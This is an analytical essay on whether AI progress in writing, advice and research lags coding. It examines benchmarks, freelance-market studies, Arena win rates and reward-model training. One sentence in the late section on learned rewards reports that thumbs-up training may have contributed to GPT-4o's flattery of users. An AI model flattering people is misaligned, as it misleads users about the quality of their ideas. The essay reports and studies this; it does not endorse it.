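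Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, criticise GDPval scores for measuring only the quality of the document. One task asks for a tool to help a US government grant manager assess risky applicants. Experts can compare two such tools, but nobody uses either one to review applications, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would prevent a bad grant. Hua and colleagues accept the scores as evidence of document quality, but not of whether a model could manage the whole grant review.

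The test also leaves out much of deciding what to do, because the prompts specify each task precisely. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Repeating that experiment with newer models would show whether this part of judgment has improved as quickly as the documents the models produce.

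A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a disastrous one as equal losses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated about 3 percent as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. A model could win more comparisons and still become riskier to use if its rare failures became more harmful.

### Expert review of open-ended research

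Research requires judgment about which ideas to pursue and when to abandon them. Peer review is an unreliable test of that judgment. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that reviewers accept.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked one or more of each paper's authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agents couldn't look up the papers' findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

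Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to patch one bug in the agent software, but the agents did the rest of the engineering themselves. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

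The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They noted that the agents had started with ideas similar to the graders' own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

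The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later criticised. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents could not tell which mattered most. They responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. But some faults were not a matter of taste, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues also found nearly all the same weaknesses when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, so they weren't confined to one model.

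These results give a baseline for measuring progress, but they don't show a trend. The personas paper is now public, so later models may have been trained on its findings, and each new round of testing will need new questions, which may be easier or harder. Giving each new set of questions to both Opus 4.8 and a current model would account for differences in difficulty. People would still choose the questions, so the tests wouldn't measure whether a model can decide what is worth studying, which may be the hardest judgment in research.

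## Reading quality from freelance demand and use

A shop owner who stops paying a freelancer for product descriptions and uses a chatbot instead has judged the chatbot's writing without being surveyed. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what people pay for or keep using. People can answer a survey carelessly, but buying requires them to give something up. However, the shop owner may have switched because the chatbot is cheaper and faster, and may even think it writes worse.

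### Stories and books

Readers' spending can contradict their ratings, as it did in the experiment with AI labels that Johnson reported. According to The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025), ChatGPT 4 wrote a short story in the style of author Jason Brown. The researchers paid more than 650 people $3.50 each to read and assess it, telling half that AI had written it and half that Brown had. Halfway through, readers rated the story, then said how much of their payment they would give up, and how much time they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending.

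The AI label lowered readers' ratings of qualities such as authenticity, but not the money or time they offered. Almost 40 percent of participants later said they would have paid less for the story if an AI had written it, so people misjudged their own spending.

Both groups read the same AI story, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pay as much for AI fiction as for Brown's own. With about 325 people in each group, it could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.22 standard deviations. The readers already wanted to know how the story ended, unlike someone choosing a book in a shop.

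Book sales record real purchases, but authors have reason to hide their use of AI. Some have lost publishing deals or had books pulled from shelves after being accused of using it, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). If successful authors hide it best, researchers will count the books they wrote with AI as human-written, which could partly explain why self-published books with signs of AI generation sold less than others.

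The average quality of new books can also be misleading. Suppose AI helps raise the number of new titles from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, and the number that readers rate highly from 100 to 150. The share of good books falls from 10 to 5 percent, yet readers have 50 more good books to choose from.

### Difference-in-differences

Freelance sites offer more detailed evidence, because clients hire for one small job at a time and can stop as soon as they find an alternative. But a fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release could be part of a general slump. Researchers allow for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected work with the change in other work over the same period. The monthly job post numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

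| Kind of work | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Bookkeeping | 500 | 450 | −10% |

If writing had declined at the same rate as bookkeeping, there would have been 900 writing posts. There were 700, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a loss of 200 posts, or 22 percent of the expected number.

The method assumes that the two kinds of work would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two changed at the same rate before its release. If ChatGPT also replaced some bookkeepers, the estimate would be too low.

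### Writing jobs after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, applied this method to about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large site where businesses hire people for remote projects. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected work from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to the comparison group.

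The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss of jobs. Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts so that they could include months without work, but when most months are empty, a change in the transformed number isn't a true percentage. They also report that the chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that writers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Combining these gives a fall of roughly 14 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.953).

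Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. According to The Decoder, posts for work that is easy to automate fell by 21 percent on average compared with manual-intensive work. Posts for writing fell the most, by 30 percent, but posts for software and web development, where the work can be verified, also fell by 21 percent.

Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers were safer than others, as they should have been if ChatGPT had replaced only mediocre writing. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings, they write that highly rated freelancers lost more than others. Their original paper calls this evidence suggestive, though, and many of the estimates behind it were not statistically significant. Even if the best freelancers did lose more, that would not prove that the ChatGPT of 2022 wrote as well as they did, because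 they charged more and didn't cut their prices much, so clients had more to save by replacing them.

### Freelance demand in 2025 and 2026

The decline has continued. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They rated each kind of work by the share of its tasks that a person could do in half the time or less with a language model, without lowering quality. After ChatGPT's release, contracts for translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7.0 percent compared with work that had no such tasks. In the last year of the data, the gap was 9.6 percent. These figures also come from transformed counts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

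Clients in exposed fields also began to choose freelancers differently. Siddiq and Zhang used freelancers' profiles to predict how many contracts each would win. In the most exposed work, credentials, reputation and self-description became a combined 7.8 percent less important to the prediction, while price became 1.1 percent more important. By the end of the period, cheaper freelancers in this work were winning 7.9 percent more contracts, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Many clients may have decided that cheaper work was good enough once everyone could use AI. But the mix of jobs may also have changed, and Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate the two explanations.

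The most recent figures on writing come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at OpenAI and Upwork. It reports that between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for content writing (such as blog posts and marketing copy) fell more than twice as fast as Upwork job posts overall. The table shows how several categories changed as a share of all job posts from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

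| Category | Change in share of posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 |
| International and immigration law | +0.41 |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | +0.20 |
| Professional and business writing | −0.10 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Content writing fell from about 1.84 to 1.27 percent of posts in a year, a drop of nearly a third. Law and brand strategy also involve a lot of writing, but their shares grew. One possible reason is that clients in those fields are paying for someone to take responsibility for a contract or a campaign, as well as for the text. The categories are too broad to test this.

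Pay has changed more through project size than through hourly rates. Chin and colleagues compared jobs that involve AI with other jobs in the same category and month. Fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher for the AI jobs, and freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 percent longer, but hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher. Even among AI-related jobs, AI-generated written content lost share between 2023 and 2025, while video production gained.

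### The Remote Labor Index

Demand data show what clients stopped buying, but not whether AI could have done the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The median time a professional had taken was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

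The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but two evaluators who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The agreement rate therefore doesn't show how well they agree on work that is close to acceptable.

The best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, the best agent was passing 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

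| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of this progress came from a better setup. The three newest models could use professional design software and had a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

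GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval but in only 6.3 percent on this index, probably mainly because many of the freelance projects require 3D models, videos or architectural drawings instead of documents. Mazeika and colleagues found that AI already did well at report writing in 2025, so the low overall rate is not evidence that AI writes badly. The index is even less useful for judging advice, because it leaves out work that involves talking with the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

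The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a model judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. It still ranked the models almost correctly, but anyone relying on it would have greatly overestimated the progress.

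### Shares and totals of use

People now use ChatGPT for much of the writing work that freelancers have lost. Chin and colleagues sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's job categories. About a quarter were about writing (14.5 percent content writing and 10.2 percent professional and business writing), and 3.7 percent were about financial planning. They left out schoolwork and conversations that fitted no category, so these are not shares of all ChatGPT use.

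Changes in such shares are easy to misread. Suppose writing falls from 40 to 25 percent of a chatbot's messages while the chatbot becomes more popular.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Messages per day | 1,000 million | 2,500 million |
| Share about writing | 40% | 25% |
| Writing messages per day | 400 million | 625 million |
| Writing messages per user per day | 4.0 | 3.1 |

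The number of writing messages rises by 56 percent even though their share falls. The number would rise whenever total use grew by more than a factor of 1.6 (40/25). Growth this fast is realistic, since generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The number of writing messages per user falls in this example, but the original users may not have lost interest. They may send as many as before while new users mostly ask for recipes. The total can also rise when the writing is bad, because someone who asks for five rewrites of a bad letter sends more messages than someone who is happy with the first draft.

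On Upwork, total posts were falling between early 2023 and early 2025, so the number of content-writing jobs fell even faster than their share.

### Reasons other than quality

Price may explain much of the switch to AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to track firms' spending on seven freelance marketplaces and on OpenAI and Anthropic. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. These figures cover all freelance work and leave out costs such as paying staff to run the AI. The most reliant firms' freelance spending was also unusually high in late 2021, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

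A client can sensibly choose worse writing when the price gap is that large. Suppose a freelancer's article costs $100 and is worth $150 to the client, while a chatbot's costs $3 and is worth $60. The client gains $50 from the freelancer and $57 from the chatbot. Speed can have the same effect, since a weaker draft today may be worth more than a better one next week.

This example also shows why demand is a poor measure of further progress. The client switches once the chatbot's article is worth more than $53. If a later model's article is worth $120, the job figures don't change, because the client has already switched. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering clients unlabelled articles by a freelancer, an old model and a new model, all at the same price.

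Clients who still hire writers may be buying AI text without knowing it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes freelancers using AI to deliver client work, so a steady number of jobs wouldn't prove that clients prefer human writing. Freelancers' own use of AI can also lower their pay. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that clients who have the same tools base the price on the shorter time the work now takes. Falling earnings may therefore partly reflect faster production. Faster production is a weaker explanation for a fall in job posts, because clients write the posts.

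A platform's rules can also affect demand, for example if higher fees lead clients to hire freelancers directly. Changes that affect all categories equally largely cancel out in a difference-in-differences comparison. Spending also fell across the seven marketplaces that Stevens tracked, so one site's rules are unlikely to be the whole cause. But if clients went elsewhere to hire writers more often than to hire other freelancers, the measured loss of writing work would be larger than the real loss.

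The wider economy could have hurt writers more than other freelancers, perhaps because businesses cut their marketing budgets. Hui and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt this. Writers' jobs and earnings followed a similar trend to other freelancers' before ChatGPT. Designers and illustrators also suffered losses almost identical to writers' after image generators appeared several months before ChatGPT, which would be a surprising coincidence if AI had no effect.

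The finding that AI reduced demand for freelance writing therefore holds up fairly well against these objections. There is much weaker evidence that AI writing is as good as the work it replaced, or that it has kept improving. Siddiq and Zhang found a larger gap in the latest year, which could mean that newer models write better, but the gap would also have grown if the models had stayed the same and more clients had learned to use them.

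## Is progress in writing and advice really slower than in coding and mathematics?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, began a textbook on training language models in 2024 and worried that AI would make it obsolete before it came out. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert reports that this didn't happen, because models became far better at coding and mathematics while their long non-fiction writing stagnated. They get single sentences right, but their chapters are badly organised, with confusing wording and random conceptual errors. Lambert estimates that they save an author only 10 to 20 percent of the effort.

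*The AI perception gap* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in April 2026 called models' capabilities "peaky" in highly technical areas and said that search, writing and advice had not made the "most noticeable and dramatic strides". In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

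Karpathy's remark is partly about what people notice, so it is consistent with either a real lag or a failure to see progress. A model can be much worse at prose than at code and still be improving at both equally fast, so a gap alone doesn't establish a growing chasm. Kapoor helped run the experiment in which AI agents did nearly all the engineering for two research projects but showed poor judgment about what to pursue. That is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

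Five checks help to separate a real lag from a measurement artifact:

1. Is progress in both kinds of work on the same scale?
2. Did the judges and prompts stay the same?
3. Can the test detect an improvement that we know is real?
4. Do independent tests agree?
5. Did anyone ask the models for their best work?

### Percentages, ratings and durations

Researchers often report progress in coding as the length of task a model can finish, progress in writing as a rating, and progress in health or law as a percentage. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and each year's gain quadruples the length of task it can finish. These invented figures show how that progress would look on each measure.

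| Year | Correct answers | Rating | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 73% | 1,174 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 88% | 1,347 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 1,521 | 64 hours |

The same progress seems to slow down when measured as a percentage, rises steadily as a rating and accelerates as a duration. Measuring writing in percentages and coding in hours would show a widening gap even if both were improving at the same rate.

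Real results are just as hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5.1 by 33 points in Arena's creative-writing ranking and by 224 points on Arena's Coding Index. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work, it leads by 4 percentage points (26.5 percent compared with 22.5). Nobody knows how many rating points for fiction equal one percentage point in law. Ranks don't solve the problem, because the number of places between two models depends on how many other models fall between them. Fable 5.2 is eight places above Fable 5.1 in writing and nine places above it in coding, which makes the two gains look almost equal.

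### The same models in several contests

A win rate means the same thing in every kind of work, since it is the share of votes that a newer model wins against an older one. The table shows win rates predicted from Arena's ratings. The first three columns come from its tables for creative writing, all text, and software and IT on 22 November 2026. The last column comes from its contest for building websites.

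| Newer and older model | Creative writing | All text | Software and IT chat | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 50.6% | 49.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | 54.7% | 50.0% | – | – |

In ordinary chat, the newer models gained more in creative writing than in software, the opposite of a lag in writing, but the differences are small. For the website contest in February 2026, Arena (2026) gave margins of error of about 17 points for models with 1,600 votes and 8 points for those with 10,000. If the chat ratings are about as precise, the gap between two models with 10,000 votes each has a margin of about 11 points (√(8² + 8²)). On that assumption, the writing leads of 20 and 33 points used in the second and third rows are probably real. Fable 5's 12-point lead is borderline, and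 the software differences are too small to distinguish from zero.

The website figure is less exact because it combines two tables. Arena (2026) listed Fable 5 at 1,654 on 19 June and the reasoning version of Opus 4.7 at 1,567 two weeks earlier. Five other models appear in both tables, and their ratings changed by between −23 and +5 points. If the 87-point gap is off by 20 points in either direction, Fable 5's true win rate is still between about 60 and 65 percent. Fable 5 also costs twice as much to run as Opus 4.7, so every column in its row measures more than the passage of time.

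### A known improvement that chat votes missed

The first row suggests that votes on software chat can fail to reflect a large improvement in coding. Voters clearly preferred the websites Fable 5 built, yet voters in software chat saw no difference between the two models. Both models can answer a quick programming question well, but visitors to the website contest can try out the sites they build. Epoch AI explains that an application also has to be appealing to do well in that contest, so the contest isn't purely a test of verifiable work.

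Creative writing has no equivalent of the website contest, so a similar improvement in fiction could go unnoticed. Win rates of 52 to 55 percent therefore show that voters think newer models write somewhat better, but the rates are a poor measure of how much better.

Random votes can't fully explain these narrow leads. If careful readers preferred Fable 5's stories as often as voters preferred its websites, about 62 percent of the time, then about 86 percent of the creative-writing votes would have to be random to reduce that to 51.7 percent. The repeated chatbot comparisons suggested a random share of 40 percent, which was probably too high.

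A better explanation is that readers can't see the difference. In the imitation contest, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of wins by 31 percentage points among expert readers but by only 13 among general readers. An improvement as large as Fable 5's on websites might barely show up in Arena's votes if it were in qualities that mostly experts notice, such as narrative voice.

### Harder requests and stricter judges

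A fair comparison over time also needs similar requests. If users ask for a short poem one year and a ten-chapter mystery the next, their satisfaction may stay flat even though the models have improved a great deal. Arena (2026) notes that the work people give to agents is becoming more varied and more complex. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so its agent rankings are a better guide to current models than to long-term progress.

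Judges' tastes also change, so someone who admired a fluent AI paragraph in 2023 may find it tiresome in 2026. Liu also warns that people's opinions about AI in general could influence how they judge its writing. Authors who fear for their livelihoods may mark it down, AI researchers may want it to succeed, and people who hear that a model solves olympiad problems may assume that it writes well.

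Complaints about AI writing are weaker evidence of a lag than blind comparisons between an old model and a new one. Complaints could continue even as the writing improves, because readers' standards could be rising too. But if readers in a blind comparison prefer the new model only slightly more often, rising standards can't easily explain it, because each reader judges both models by the same standard.

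### Agreement between tests

Website votes, records of agents' work and METR's timed tasks all show large improvements in coding. These measures have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Tests of fiction agree much less. Models from 2026 dominate Arena's creative-writing ranking, but scores on creativity tests have risen little since 2023, and GPT-5.2 did better with model judges than with human ones. GPT-4.5 still ranks above GPT-5 High for writing, but not for mathematics. A difference in judges or method is unlikely to explain that reversal, because both rankings apply the same formula to votes from the same site. The reversal suggests that at least one company improved its models' mathematics without improving their fiction.

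### Best effort and default output

People give models much more time and money for coding than for writing. When Fable 5.2 worked as a coding agent on Arena, its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour. Its median task in ordinary text chat, which includes creative writing, cost 24 cents. In an hour, a coding agent can run its program, read the error messages and try again many times. Coding tasks are bigger, but a model that gets one attempt at a story has no similar chance to find and correct its mistakes.

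Lambert asked Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, and it quickly produced a poem. When he asked about its process, its reply described a minimal plan and no revision of a draft. A model's description of its own process is weak evidence, but the speed of the response is consistent with it. Lambert thinks that making models work longer and consult other models as judges before answering would improve the results, but not transform their writing.

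Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026). A checking program scores a draft on several criteria and finds the weakest one. The model then makes one repair, and the program keeps the new version only if it scores higher. To choose a checking program, the researchers take a good answer, damage it in one way, such as by adding an unsupported claim, and test which programs detect the damage. They compare the programs on the type of damage each detects least well, and select the one that does best.

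On six sets of open-ended tasks, answers that went through one round of checking and repair beat the same model's ordinary answers 59 percent of the time with a small model and 57 percent with a larger one. On a chess-style rating scale, those rates equal leads of about 63 and 50 points, more than the 41 points that separate Arena's leader for creative writing from a year-old model. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and judges all differ, but it shows that one round of checking and repair can matter about as much as a year of new releases. A test of default output would miss this improvement.

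The way people set up a task can also hide what a model can do. *The AI perception gap* describes how Workflowly, a company that automates paperwork, got mediocre results when it gave the work directly to an agent. The same model did much better once the company let it write code to search case files and fill in the forms. This is one company's account of its own product, but it fits the pattern in coding, where models do best when they can test their work.

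### Why training may favour code

The best argument for a real lag is that developers can train models more effectively when a program can check the answers. A model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Lambert credits this method with greatly reducing errors in mathematics and code, and thinks writing lacks good training data for a similar improvement.

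Errors matter especially in long texts because later parts build on earlier ones. Suppose a chapter depends on 200 choices about what to explain and in what order, and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 13 percent of chapters will have no mistakes (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent accuracy, 82 percent will. Judging chapters as pass or fail can also hide progress. An author who accepts only flawless chapters would reject more than 98 percent of them whether the error rate per choice was 5 percent or 2 percent, and might conclude that the model had not improved.

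Xu and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a good checker is worth. Suppose a model writes two answers and a judge picks one. Compared with choosing at random, the judge raises the chance of an adequate answer by

gain = (*q* / 2) × (2*a* − 1)

where *q* is the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is adequate, and *a* is how often the judge picks the right one in those pairs. If *q* is 40 percent, a perfect checker adds 20 percentage points. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time adds 12 points. One that is right 54 percent of the time, about the average for untrained judges on WritingPreferenceBench, adds only 1.6. Training involves more than picking the better of two answers, but it faces the same problem, because a weak judge gives the model little information about what to repeat.

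### Training on preferences and rubrics

Developers can respond by building better judges. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that first writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks the better of two answers. Its training data included about 43,000 story comparisons from LitBench. Training raised the largest version's accuracy on LitBench from 68.8 to 80.7 percent. By Xu and colleagues' formula, with *q* again at 40 percent, this improvement in accuracy would raise the gain from about 7.5 to 12.3 points.

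Wei and colleagues then used the judge to train a writing model. The model writes several answers to a request, and the judge compares each answer with another chosen at random. The winning answer gets 2 points and the losing answer gets −2. The model also loses 5 points if it plans before writing a short piece such as a poem, or fails to plan before writing a long story. Further penalties discourage stories that are too short and poems that are too long.

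They report significantly better performance across a range of writing tasks and call the model's ability to tell when to plan "emergent". That description is hard to accept, because the reward directly penalized planning at the wrong time. The penalty was larger than the 4-point difference between winning and losing a comparison, so choosing the right procedure affected the reward more than writing the better text.

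The design is also limited because it compares the model's drafts only with each other. If they all share a fault, such as the same sentimental ending, the comparison can't penalise it. Examples by good writers can introduce something the model doesn't already do. That may be one reason why fine-tuning on authors' books changed expert readers' verdict in the imitation contest without any judge to reward the model.

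It is unclear how far gains from learned rewards carry over to other readers and tasks. Several existing reward models did little better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, and in persuasion a reward model helped open models much more than commercial ones. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Xu and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their method also improved GPT-5.4's answers, but the method changes how a model works on a request rather than the model itself.

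Learned rewards can improve open-ended work, but less reliably than programs that check code can improve coding. Progress is therefore plausibly slower wherever developers depend on learned rewards, though we can't tell from this how much slower.

### Fiction, non-fiction, advice and strategy

Weak measurement probably explains much of the apparent lag in fiction. Newer Claude models gained at least as much in votes on creative writing as in votes on software chat, and those votes are too insensitive to show how large either improvement was. But OpenAI's ranking for writing fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which suggests that some of the lag was real, at least for that company in 2025.

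A real lag is most likely in book-length non-fiction. Lambert is only one author and has a book to sell, but an expert who works with whole chapters can notice faults that a reader of a single page would miss. A lag is less likely in shorter professional documents, since models improved rapidly on GDPval. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions and supporting files, which fits Lambert's view that models do best with plenty of context.

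In counselling, we can't yet tell whether progress is slow. Professionals already preferred 2024 models' replies to those of therapists, so that comparison has limited room to show further improvement. The tests for specific faults gave mixed results for GPT-5. Scores on physicians' rubrics for health answers have risen a lot, which suggests that models improve quickly at things experts can list in advance. But no trial has compared two generations of models by how much their users recover.

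The best evidence of slow progress that isn't just a measurement artifact comes from persuasion experiments. They were sensitive enough to detect a difference between two versions of GPT-4o, yet training with ten times as much computing power raised persuasion by less than 2 points. Nobody can convert those points into hours of coding, so this doesn't establish how far persuasion lags behind coding.

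In strategy, progress depends on how much of the problem someone else has defined. Models have improved steadily at forecasting, where the question is given and the answer eventually becomes known. *DAYJOB* requires agents to work out what a legal client needs before producing the work, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.4 percent on it, compared with 36.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That suggests some progress at deciding what to do, although Surge AI designed and scored the test, and two models are too few to establish a trend. A real lag is most likely in open-ended research, because agents built on two companies' models showed nearly all the same weaknesses there.
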